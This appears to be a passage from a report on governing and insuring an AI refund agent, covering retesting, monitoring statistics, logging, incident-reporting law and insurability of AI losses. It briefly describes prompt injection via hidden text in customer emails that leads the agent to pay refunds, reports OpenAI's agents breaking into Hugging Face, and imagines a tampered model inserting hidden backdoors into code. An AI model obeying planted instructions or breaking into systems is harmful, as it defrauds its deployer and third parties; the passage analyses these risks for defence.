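| A change to the refund policy, the instructions, the harness or the supplier's default settings | Repeat the tests | One line can affect many cases |
| A new attack on similar agents | Repeat the attack tests | The old tests did not include it |
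| An alarm from monitoring | Repeat the tests while clerks approve every refund | The cause is unknown |
| A spelling correction in a fixed reply, or new products under the same policy | Note only | The agent's decisions should not change |

If a repeated test gives a result outside the range in the original assessment, the retailer should do a full reassessment. It should also do one every year, because many minor changes can add up to a different agent.

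*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an affected agent is suspended as soon as the supplier releases a new model version and reinstated only after it passes validation again. That is reasonable when the agent has to move to the new version, but the retailer would need enough clerks to handle 1,000 cases a day during the suspension. If the agent can stay on its old version, the retailer can test the new one without suspending the agent.

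Repeat tests should compare individual cases as well as average scores. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. On an instruction-following test, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points, but the success rate fell by at least 20 points on 8.3% of the items. The next upgrade lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when marking ignored small differences in format. The study used single questions rather than agent runs, but similar formatting differences could make an agent's refunds fail if the payment service rejects badly formatted requests.

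*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure: the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different type of outcome. Suppose the retailer replays 500 past cases, and in 20 of them the new version pays where the old one refused, or the reverse. The share is

20 / 500 = 4%,

and staff can read all 20. They should also run the old version twice, because an agent may disagree with itself. If those two runs differ in 2% of cases, about half of the 4% may be noise. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suspects a silent change by the supplier. A single failure like that could just as well be ordinary variation.

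The measure misses a refund that rises from £30 to £60, because both outcomes count as "pay", so the retailer needs to compare amounts separately. *RADE* also recommends adding fresh cases to the fixed set. Otherwise, developers may gradually tune the agent to the tests while customers' complaints change.

### Releasing a change in stages

Tests before release will miss some faults, so the retailer can give a new version only a few cases at first. In a case study in IMDA's framework, GovTech Singapore introduced its coding assistants in stages. It began with its own staff, lower-risk systems and no connections to outside tools, and built central logging before opening the assistants to other agencies. The apprentice approach works similarly for a new agent, but staging is also useful for every major update.

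If the new version handles 5% of the retailer's cases and gets 2% of them wrong, it causes one faulty case a day instead of 20. But at 50 cases a day, the retailer needs 20 days to see 1,000 cases, and the supplier may not allow that long. According to Facchini, Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, promises only two to three weeks' notice before it removes a model, and three days' notice before it redirects requests to another.

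A small release can also miss problems that depend on scale. A fraud ring may not find the new version while that version handles only one email in 20.

### How long a doubled fault rate stays hidden

Triggers work only if someone knows about the change. Monitoring can reveal changes that went unnoticed, and how quickly it does so depends on how many outcomes the retailer checks.

Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of its 1,000 daily cases wrong, and an unannounced change raises this to 2%. If the retailer checks every outcome, it expects 10 faults a day before the change and 20 after it. The normal day-to-day variation, measured as a standard deviation, is

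√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 faults.

An alarm set at 20 faults is therefore about three standard deviations above normal and would go off by chance about once in 300 days. After the change, it has a 53% chance of going off each day and a 95% chance of going off within four days.

If staff audit only 20 random cases a day, they expect one fault every five days before the change and two every five days after it. They learn almost nothing from a single day's audit, so they have to add up a month of results. In that month's 600 cases, they expect 6 faults at the old rate and 12 at the new one.

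| Cases checked per day | Alarm | False alarms | Time to a roughly 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 faults in a day | One in 300 days | 4 days |
| 100 | 14 faults in a week | One in 18 months | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 10 faults in a month | One a year | 2 months |

At £40 per fault, the ten extra faults cost £400 a day, or £1,600 over four days and £24,000 over two months. A sensible compromise is to audit 100 cases a day for the first four weeks after any significant change, then return to 20. Meanwhile, software can check every case for simpler faults, such as two refunds for one item, though it can't reliably judge whether a refusal was fair.

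The calculation assumes that staff recognise every fault they check. If they catch 70%, as the clerks did with the planted errors, the retailer has to lower the alarm thresholds to match. A single total can also hide a serious change. If wrongful refusals of customers who write in imperfect English doubled from three a day to six, the total would rise only from 10 to 13, and the alarm at 20 would go off on about 4% of days. The retailer should therefore count the main hazards separately. It also needs a much faster alarm for runaway faults, based on the average refund over the past hour.

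Running a fixed set of test cases every day helps separate changes in the model from changes in what customers send. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used such daily tests on chat products. Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor's release. Giving political opinions is very different from handling refunds, but a monthly test could easily have missed such a brief change.

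### What to log

After an alarm, someone has to find out what happened. The retailer may not be able to run the failed case again, because the model may respond differently or the supplier may have withdrawn it. The log must therefore be enough on its own. Reid and colleagues recommend recording the whole chain of actions, intermediate results and relevant context. For each run of the refund agent, that means:

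- the time, a unique run number and the manager responsible for the agent
- the model name requested and the name returned, with the versions of the harness, settings, instructions and refund policy
- the customer's original email, including any hidden text
- the order record as it stood at the time, since a later case may change it
- every tool call and response, including errors, delays and repeated attempts
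- any human approval, and what the approver saw
- the final payment, record change and reply.

If a customer receives two refunds for one kettle, the times of the tool calls will show whether a late confirmation caused the second payment. A log of only the final outcome would show two valid refunds but not the cause of the second.

The agent should have its own login, because a shared one makes it hard to tell its actions from a clerk's. IMDA advises that nobody should be able to delete the records of failures. But these records contain customers' personal data, so the retailer can't keep everything forever. It could block changes to the records for a set period, restrict who can read them, and then delete what it no longer needs.

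### Reporting duties in late 2026

No law in force in the UK or EU seems to require an ordinary deployer to report a failure simply because an AI agent caused it. The AI-specific reporting duties now in force mostly apply to developers of the most powerful models, and even these duties have gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that similar incidents in future may not be reportable in the EU either. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting to cover agents and openly available models as well.

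The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and to keep logs for at least six months. These duties have been postponed to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*), and they wouldn't apply to the refund agent anyway.

Older laws apply to some of the same failures. Under UK data protection law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to those people is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. EU banks and insurers must report major IT incidents under separate rules, whether or not AI was involved.

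If the refund agent sent a customer's address to someone dangerous, the retailer would have to do both. If the agent ran out of control over a weekend, the retailer would not have to report it to any AI regulator.

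## Whether the remaining risk can be insured

The retailer expects the refund agent to cost it about £147,000 a year in losses even with safeguards, nearly all from the ten cases a day that go wrong. Insurance would be a poor way to cover these losses because they are so predictable that an insurer would have to charge at least as much, plus its expenses. Insurance makes more sense for losses that are unlikely in any one year but too large to absorb. For example, the testers may have missed a way around the £50,000 daily cap, in which case an agent that malfunctioned all weekend could still cost £510,000. Customers could also sue over biased refusals.

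### Pooling, premiums and limits

An insurer collects a fairly small payment, the premium, from each of many customers. It pays the few who suffer a loss, up to a maximum called the limit. The insurer can predict the total loss much more easily than any one customer's loss.

Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of losing £1 million in any year, and one insurer covers them all in full. It expects to pay

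1,000 × 0.01 × £1 million = £10 million a year.

If the losses are independent, the number of firms that suffer one has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1,

so most years cost the insurer between £7 million and £13 million. More than 20 firms would have a loss in only about one year in 650. An insurer with £20 million available could therefore pay every claim in almost any year.

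Half of that £20 million can come from premiums and the rest from investors, who expect a return for risking their money. If they want 8% a year, their £10 million costs £800,000, or £800 per firm. Each firm then pays £10,800, plus a share of the insurer's running costs, and is insured against a £1 million loss that might ruin it.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial, meaning they concern the pattern of losses and what the insurer knows about it. Two concern the market and two concern society.

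Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied the criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. They wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. They rated each criterion as presenting minimal challenges, some challenges, or a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models.

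| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Rating for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial: randomness | Losses happen by chance | Some challenges |
| Actuarial: maximum possible loss | The insurer could pay for the worst event | Violation |
| Actuarial: average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Violation |
| Actuarial: loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to estimate their rate | Minimal challenges |
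| Actuarial: information asymmetry | The customer knows little about the risk that the insurer doesn't | Violation |
| Market: adequate premiums | The price covers the losses, and customers can afford it | Some challenges |
| Market: coverage limits | The maximum payout is high enough for customers | Some challenges |
| Societal: public policy | The cover fits society's values | Some challenges |
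| Societal: legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear enough to define it | Some challenges |

In their summary of the report, Jia and colleagues name the same three violations. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, counts five criteria with some challenges and one with minimal challenges. That one appears to be loss frequency, because Jia and colleagues expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from. (One passage in the CSIS paper lists loss frequency as a violation in place of average loss, which looks like a slip.)

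The maximum loss is a problem for insurers because faulty AI-written code could disrupt many companies at once, and a failure in healthcare or finance might last a long time. The average loss is likely to be high, and it is hard to estimate because the same technology can cause harms as different as misdiagnosing a patient and copying a protected image. Insurers also struggle to check how a company uses AI and what it does to prevent failures.

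The milder problems mostly come from uncertainty. Unless somebody has tested a system thoroughly, an insurer can't tell whether a failure was bad luck or a fault that will recur. It may then raise the premium beyond what small firms can afford, or refuse to offer a high limit. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies in mid-2026 covered at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be ample for the refund agent, but OpenAI faces claims in the billions and reportedly has cover of up to $300 million.

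The two societal criteria concern what insurers ought to pay for. Courts and legislators are still settling who is liable for AI-generated content, and the public may object to insuring discriminatory output. In *Insights*, a short article on the same work, Eling, Jia and Wang add that insurance could make reckless use of AI easier.

Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. A bigger weakness is that they rate a whole technology, while an insurer covers particular losses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense Berliner's criteria into six and apply them to individual perils. Two common perils meet all six: hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, and model drift, where a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. The failure of a foundation model that many companies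 share does not meet the criteria for independent losses, a bounded maximum loss and an affordable price. These ratings are also judgements, but they make it easier to see which parts of the risk are hard to insure.

### When the system acts as well as writes

The Geneva Association's report covers agents mainly in a short contribution by Christoph Krieg of the insurance technology company Peak3. Krieg worries that an agent can take harmful actions without a direct human instruction, which may make it hard to trace the cause or decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible. Krieg expects insurability to depend heavily on how well companies govern their agents.

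Speed matters too. A reader may catch a chatbot's mistake before relying on it, but an agent's payment goes out at once.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, believe that the worst AI incidents are becoming more serious, citing a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 and wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses take these risks seriously.) These incidents are weak evidence about agents, because the best-known lawsuit concerns a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT. They make a stronger case that as agents move into buildings, vehicles and factories, insurers will face claims for injuries and property damage as well as financial losses.

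Some of Berliner's criteria are easier to meet when a system takes actions rather than only producing text. Software can limit what an agent does, as the £200 limit and the daily cap do, but nothing similar limits the damages for a libellous sentence. A wrong refund also has an exact amount and time, so the retailer can prove that loss far more easily than damage to its reputation. With 1,000 cases a day, the retailer also quickly builds up a record of ordinary faults.

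Attacks are harder to classify. Prompt injection is deliberate, but so is burglary, which insurers cover because it is an accident from the householder's point of view. Prompt injection is easier to repeat than burglary, however, because a fraudster whose hidden text works on one refund agent can send it to every retailer that uses a similar agent.

When a customer has a claim, responsibility is clearer than Krieg suggests, because the deployer is generally liable for what its agent does. An insurer that pays the claim would normally try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it would not get much from the model's supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, limit its total liability to what the deployer paid in the previous 12 months.

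The narrow agent is therefore easier to insure than a chatbot in some respects. A general-purpose assistant has few of these advantages, because nobody can say what the largest loss it could cause would be.

### A thousand policies and one model

The calculation for the 1,000 firms assumed independent losses. Now suppose that all of them use the same foundation model. It fails once in a hundred years, and every firm then loses £1 million. Each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss in any year, and the insurer still expects to pay

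0.01 × 1,000 × £1 million = £10 million a year.

Insurers call losses correlated when a single cause hits many policyholders at once. An insurer covering such losses might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other.

| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | £10 million | £10 million |
| Standard deviation | About £3 million | About £100 million |
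| Chance of a year above £20 million | 1 in 650 | 1 in 100 |
| Money needed to pay claims | £20 million, except in that one year in 650 | £1 billion |
| Premium per firm, before running costs | £10,800 | £89,200 |

The last row again assumes that investors want 8% a year. They now have to supply £990 million instead of £10 million, which costs £79,200 per firm. Few firms would pay £89,200 a year to avoid an expected loss of £10,000. Insuring more firms doesn't help, since each new firm that uses the model adds another £1 million to the claims the insurer could face.

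Even a small shared risk can cause very large losses for an insurer. If only one-tenth of each firm's risk came from the shared model and the rest were independent, the insurer would still face a £1 billion bill once in a thousand years. The standard deviation of its losses would be about £32 million, ten times as large as if all the losses were independent.

Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments use foundation models from three providers. A mistake by one of them could therefore cause many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares the danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world.

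Insurers cover hurricanes, which cause many losses at once, by insuring houses in different regions and measuring the wind. Leung and colleagues point out that a faulty model affects every company that uses it, wherever the company is, and that the fault has no obvious scale of severity. An insurer could look for customers that use different models, but this may spread the risk less than it hopes, because different models often make the same mistakes.

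Still, the example of the 1,000 firms is an extreme case. One fault in a model will cause very different losses in different companies, depending on what each lets the model do. Suppose that 1,000 retailers used the refund agent, and a fault in the shared model gave them all a runaway weekend. Without daily caps they would lose

1,000 × £510,000 = £510 million,

and with caps 1,000 × £60,000 = £60 million. The cap saved a single retailer only £9,000 a year on average. To an insurer it could be worth far more, because it cuts the worst weekend by £450 million.

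### What the insurer cannot see

Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If an insurer repaid every fraudulent refund in full, the retailer might stop scanning emails for hidden text, or raise the agent's limit from £200 to £500 to save its clerks some work.

Adverse selection happens earlier, when companies decide whether to buy. Suppose 500 careful firms each have an expected loss of £5,000 a year from their agents, and 500 careless firms each have an expected loss of £15,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone about £10,000. Some careful firms decide this is too much and leave, so the average loss of the remaining customers rises and the insurer has to charge more. If all the careful firms eventually leave, the price reaches £15,000 and the insurer covers only the careless firms.

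An insurer can reduce both problems by inspecting its customers, but it has to know what to look for. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants about AI. CSIS quotes the association's conclusion that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI.

Trout and colleagues point to a mismatch between two other surveys. Nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's (the people who judge risks and set the terms of cover) thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap is suggestive, but the two groups answered different questions, and a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature policy on agents.

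An insurer and its customer may both lack accurate information about the customer's AI agents, because suppliers can change a model or add agent functions without the customer noticing. A retailer's honest answers to an insurer's questionnaire in January could be wrong by March. Standard remedies for information asymmetry won't solve this, because they assume that one side has the facts and needs a reason to reveal them.

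### Who wants cover

Businesses seem keen to buy insurance for generative AI. In February 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make or influence their organisation's insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their current insurance costs. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2025), about half would pay 10% to 20% more, and over 15% would pay more than that.

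Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise interpreting it cautiously. Respondents did not have to pay the amounts they named, and the survey admitted only people whose organisations already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms also believed that their existing policies covered these risks, so some may be reluctant to pay extra for cover they think they already have.

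If firms really paid the extra 10% to 20% they said they would, a firm that spends £100,000 a year on insurance would pay another £10,000 to £20,000. That is roughly enough for the £10,800 premium when losses are independent, but far less than the £89,200 premium when all firms share a model.

The survey also found higher demand among firms that used generative AI often or had suffered a severe failure. This may be a sign of adverse selection, which occurs when the keenest buyers are riskier in ways that an insurer would miss. Jia and colleagues are right to warn insurers about this, but we can't tell from the survey whether it is happening, and the pattern has other possible explanations. A firm that uses AI every day has more to insure, and an insurer can see that and charge for it. A firm that has had a severe failure may have become more careful.

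### What the loss data show

An insurer would normally set the £10,800 premium from years of claims. For AI it has lawsuits, news reports and a few large settlements.

According to CSIS, Testudo Global, a company that sells AI liability cover, found that the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But a cumulative total can only rise, and this one started before ChatGPT existed. An estimate by Wolfe Research is easier to use. It puts the number of AI-related lawsuits that consumers filed against US businesses in 2025 at about 800, 140% more than a year earlier.

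We can't tell from either figure whether AI is becoming riskier, because companies are also using much more of it. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. The lawsuits in the Wolfe estimate rose 2.4 times while that happened, so lawsuits per dollar of spending may have fallen. The comparison is crude, since people often sue long after the event and many of those lawsuits will never lead to a payment.

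The sizes of losses vary enormously. CSIS lists four examples:

- C$812 that Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's advice, including interest and fees
- $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost when criminals used AI to impersonate its executives
- a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries
- $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

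CSIS concludes that a premium based on such figures would be a guess. That is true of a single premium for all AI, but the four cases have little in common. Criminals used AI against Arup, Anthropic's case was about copyright, and the Google figure is an amount claimed, not paid. Insurers wouldn't set home premiums by averaging house fires with refinery explosions. The retailer's insurer needs to know how much wrong refunds vary, and none of these cases would show that.

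Claims data would be much better, but Leung and colleagues found none in public. As of June 2026, the specialist insurers Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI liability cover for less than two years. The reinsurer Munich Re had a longer record but did not publish its losses. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the available cover with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model slowly becomes less accurate, but they found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. The insurers aren't necessarily wrong, because drift rarely makes the news.

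Public incident records also usually omit the cost. *Whose Risks Count?*, for example, can't determine whether an incident that a company left out of its disclosures cost it anything. Even a complete set of claims would leave out wrongful refusals that customers never contest, so those refusals would not affect the premium.

Past claims also go out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task an agent can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean larger losses, but companies will probably give more capable agents more important work.

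### Losses without a probability

All this suggests that insurers need more data and better models. Gen Re, a reinsurer, argued in August 2026 that these would not be enough for the largest AI and cyber events, because no probability exists for a model to estimate.

Gen Re's argument starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has a known probability, and uncertainty, which doesn't. Gen Re illustrates this with two urns, an example from Daniel Ellsberg. The first holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so a ticket that pays £20 if the next marble drawn is amber is worth £1. The second also holds 20 marbles, but the urn is frosted and nobody knows how many are amber, so the same ticket could be worth anything from nothing to £20.

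Gen Re then imagines an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each has a limit of $2 million and an average premium of $15,000, which brings in $150 million a year. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000:

200 × $250,000 = $50 million.

The insurer knows these figures from its own records, so this part of the business is like the first urn.

Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody has tampered with its foundation model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in for attackers. Nothing like this appears in any insurer's records. The insurer can't calculate an expected loss, but it can calculate the most it would have to pay:

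4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion,

or more than 50 times its yearly premiums.

The price would depend largely on a guess at the probability. If the insurer assumed the event would happen once in 1,000 years, expected losses would rise by $8 million a year, or $800 per policy. If it assumed once in 100 years, they would rise by $8,000 per policy, more than half of the current premium. No existing record could show which assumption is better. Gen Re therefore wants insurers to limit or exclude coverage for such events, because a limit holds whatever the probability is.

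Leung and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They think the probability of a foundation-model failure can be partly assessed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish information about past outages and faults. The two positions are compatible if they concern different events. An insurer could probably use those records to price cover for a two-hour outage, but they would help little with pricing cover for a poisoned model.

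Governments have sometimes helped cover extreme risks that private insurers would not cover alone. The UK set up Pool Re in 1993 after bombings in London, and the US passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Trout and colleagues believe that private insurers could barely pay for an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to pay most of the cost of anything much larger. By that estimate, the market as a whole could pay for Gen Re's $8 billion event, though the imaginary insurer could not. Leung and colleagues expect a government scheme to come last, if at all, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

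### Insuring without good data

Insurers have often started selling cover before they had good data. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and had very low limits, and insurers widened them as they gained experience. Jia and colleagues expect insurance for generative AI to develop similarly and urge insurers to begin with small trials.

Lior (2022) argues in *Insuring AI* that insurers can often adapt existing policies instead of inventing new ones. The UK did this for self-driving cars in 2018, when the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act extended ordinary motor insurance to them.

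The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers could learn to price ordinary incidents involving agents from poor data, while largely refusing to cover the biggest ones. Cyber insurers did this, but their market took about 20 years to mature, by CSIS's estimate, and Trout and colleagues doubt that AI will change slowly enough for insurers to learn in the same way. Cyber insurers also did not solve the problem that worries Gen Re. Lloyd's still requires separate cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks.

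Insurers can use scenario models to partly make up for missing claims data. They describe an event, work out which customers it would affect and add up what each policy would pay. Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has published a list of scenarios for different types of insurance. In one, an airline's AI system makes a bad weather prediction and delays flights. In others, an AI tool gives a client wrong advice, or a lender's system discriminates against applicants.

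These exercises are good at revealing old policies that would pay for AI losses nobody had thought about, but less good at showing how often such losses will happen. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that the only option for AI catastrophes is to borrow figures from similar events, such as cloud outages and attacks through shared software. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone notices when a cloud service stops, while an agent that pays the wrong refunds appears to be working. Gen Re accepts scenario models for the events they describe, but objects that they don't cover events nobody has described.

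An insurer can use tests of the agent itself to assess the risk of ordinary faults. Trout and colleagues suggest using test scores in place of claims data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes examining what an agent can access, whether it can delete or run things, and how easily someone can reverse its actions. The paper compares these features with public cyber incidents and finds that they cover the main kinds of loss, but it acknowledges that this doesn't show how often agents cause such losses.

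Narrow cover based on tests already exists. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 through a product called aiSure. Its experts examine a model and use its error rate to set the price, and Munich Re pays if the model performs worse than promised. This avoids several of Berliner's problems, because the insurer inspects the model and both sides can measure the failure. Eight years of sales show that Munich Re considers the business worthwhile, but without published losses, outsiders can't tell whether it has set the right price.

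The refund agent could have similar cover. Suppose that an insurer agrees to pay £40 for every wrong case above 2% of the month's total. If the fault rate rises from its usual 1% to 3% for a month of 30,000 cases, the payment is

0.01 × 30,000 × £40 = £12,000.

The retailer hardly needs insurance for that. A supplier that had promised the same performance to 1,000 retailers might need it badly, since one faulty update could cost it £12 million. The insurer would again have correlated losses, even though each fault was small and easy to measure. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re limits what it will pay on each guarantee and requires regular reports, which should help it notice when many customers' models start failing together.

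## What an insurer would need to see and write into a policy

Before covering the refund agent, an insurer needs evidence of how well the agent works and a contract that states which losses the insurer will pay for. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* sets out what the reinsurer would require for systems that produce text or images. Munich Re sells this insurance, so it has an interest in presenting AI as insurable, but it also loses money if its conditions are too weak.

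### Munich Re's conditions

Munich Re is willing to cover false, made-up or harmful output on these conditions:

1. The tests concern a single specified task.
2. The developer defines the range of inputs, for example by restricting topics and fixing the format.
3. Both sides agree exactly what counts as a failure.
4. The tests cover all of those inputs or a representative sample.
5. If the system runs on another company's foundation model, the developer monitors it continuously.
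6. The insurer can pause the cover, change the threshold for payment or change the price when the foundation model gets worse.

The refund agent meets most of these at least partly, but a general-purpose assistant, which reads files, browses the web and sends emails for its users, meets hardly any.

| Condition | Refund agent | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Yes: refunds on the retailer's own orders | No: users choose the task |
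| Defined inputs | Partly: the topic is narrow, but anyone can write anything | No |
| Agreed failure | Mostly: a wrong amount is clear, a wrong refusal less so | Only for obvious harms, such as deleting a file without permission |
| Representative tests | Yes for ordinary complaints, no for attacks | No: there is no list of uses to sample from |
| Monitoring | Yes: daily test cases and audits | Partly: fixed tests reveal little about other uses |
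| Pausing or repricing | Workable if clerks can take over | Hard to price, because nobody knows the new failure rate |

The range of inputs is the refund agent's weakest point. The retailer could narrow it by replacing email with a form that asks for an order number, an item and a reason from a menu. The form would also make the agent less likely to open the wrong order. But customers would still need a box in which to describe what happened, and a fraudster could use it to give the agent instructions.

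The contract also has to define a wrong refund. It could count a case as wrong if two senior clerks independently review the full record and both conclude that the agent broke the refund policy. Suppose the agent refunds both kettles because the policy says to "refund the order". The clerks know what the retailer meant and mark the case as wrong, but the insurer could reply that the agent followed the policy as written. The contract should state whether the policy's wording or the retailer's intention counts.

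The retailer can take a representative sample of ordinary complaints from its past emails, but fraudsters deliberately write messages that no sample contains. For privacy violations, Munich Re suggests simulating many attacks and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. The insurer would also need to know how many attacks will arrive, and the retailer's experts could only estimate that number to within a factor of 100.

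A company could still insure a general-purpose assistant for one listed task, such as summarising contracts. After a loss, the company would have to show that the assistant was doing that task at the time. This could be difficult if the assistant had read a contract, searched the web and emailed a client in a single run.

The power to pause cover protects the insurer from an update that affects many customers at once, but it could leave the retailer uninsured just as the agent starts to fail. Insurers often stop selling hurricane cover when a storm approaches, but they honour policies already sold. A fairer clause would cover losses until the insurer gives notice, and for a few days afterwards so clerks can take over from the agent. The retailer should also ask what evidence justifies a pause, because Munich Re's terms let the insurer pause cover if it merely expects the foundation model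 to get worse.

### A guarantee that pays above 2%

The performance guarantee described earlier pays £40 for every wrong case above 2% of the month's total. At the normal rate of 1%, the agent gets 300 of its 30,000 monthly cases wrong. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is

√(30,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 17.2 cases.

The guarantee pays only above 600 wrong cases, which is

(600 − 300) / 17.2 ≈ 17

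standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would practically never produce such a month. Even a guarantee that paid above 1.2%, or 360 cases, would pay by chance less than once in 200 years.

A payout would therefore almost always mean that something had changed. The insurer cares what changed, because some changes would lead other policyholders to claim in the same month.

| What changed | Who else might claim |
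|---|---|
| The supplier updated the foundation model | Any customer that uses it |
| Fraudsters shared a message that fools refund agents | Retailers with similar agents |
| A manufacturer shipped a faulty batch, which led to unusual complaints | Other shops that sell the product |
| The retailer made a mistake in its own refund policy | Nobody |

Munich Re has paid a claim that it attributes to chance. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), the head of its AI insurance team describes the claim, which involved a model for detecting financial fraud. The model's performance fell because it happened to receive more difficult cases than the developers had expected from its training data. The developers had done nothing wrong, and the underlying data had not changed systematically.

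One possible explanation is that fewer cases counted. A fraud detector may check millions of payments, but if its developer promises to catch 99% of frauds, only the frauds matter. Chance has much more effect on small numbers, as the refund agent's own guarantee would show if it handled fewer cases:

| Cases per month | Normal number wrong | Guarantee pays above | How often chance alone triggers it |
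|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | One month in 13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | One month in 650 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 600 | Practically never |

Another possibility is that the difficult cases arrived together. Suppose 10% of complaints are difficult and the agent gets 5.5% of those wrong, but only 0.5% of the easy ones. Its overall fault rate is

0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%.

If difficult complaints rise above 30% of the total, the overall rate passes 2%, even though the agent is no worse at handling either kind. With 30,000 independent complaints, the share would not rise from 10% to 30% by chance either, so the cause would probably be outside the agent, such as the faulty batch.

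Michael Berger also describes a claim with a clearer cause. The relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changed, the customer's monitoring missed the change for too long, and restoring performance took a couple of months. Berger had not seen a loss caused by a developer's mistake. That may not hold for agents, since a deployer can change an agent's behaviour by editing one sentence. The interview doesn't give the number or size of claims, so these cases can't show how often such losses occur.

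The calculation for 30,000 cases also assumes that somebody finds every fault. If staff audit 20 cases a day, they check 600 a month, and the guarantee would pay when they found more than 12 wrong. At the agent's normal fault rate of 1%, an unlucky sample would trigger a payment about once in ten years. If the true rate rose to 3%, the audit would still have about a 9% chance each month of finding too few faults to trigger a payment. Auditing 100 cases a day would almost eliminate both mistaken and missed payments. The contract should therefore state how many cases the retailer checks, who selects them and who decides disputed ones.

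### When an agent causes a loss without a break-in

The retailer may already have cyber insurance, but such policies usually pay after a specific security event. Claims Journal gives the examples of an employee who steals data without authorisation and an attack that takes down a server. An agent can lose money while using access the retailer deliberately gave it, so it may be unclear whether any event triggered the policy.

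| Loss | Likely dispute |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email leads to a £200 refund | Whether a planted instruction is unauthorised access |
| The agent emails a customer's address to a stranger | Whether the policy covers accidental disclosure as well as theft |
| The agent misreads the refund policy for weeks | There was no attacker and no breach |
| The agent pays £200 on every request over a weekend | There was no attacker and no breach |

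Leung and colleagues use prompt injection as an example of a loss where coverage depends on disputed policy wording. The retailer could argue that the fraudster had no permission to direct its payments. The insurer could argue that the fraudster only sent an email to a public address, and that the agent then used its own valid login. Both arguments seem reasonable, so the retailer should settle the question before buying the policy.

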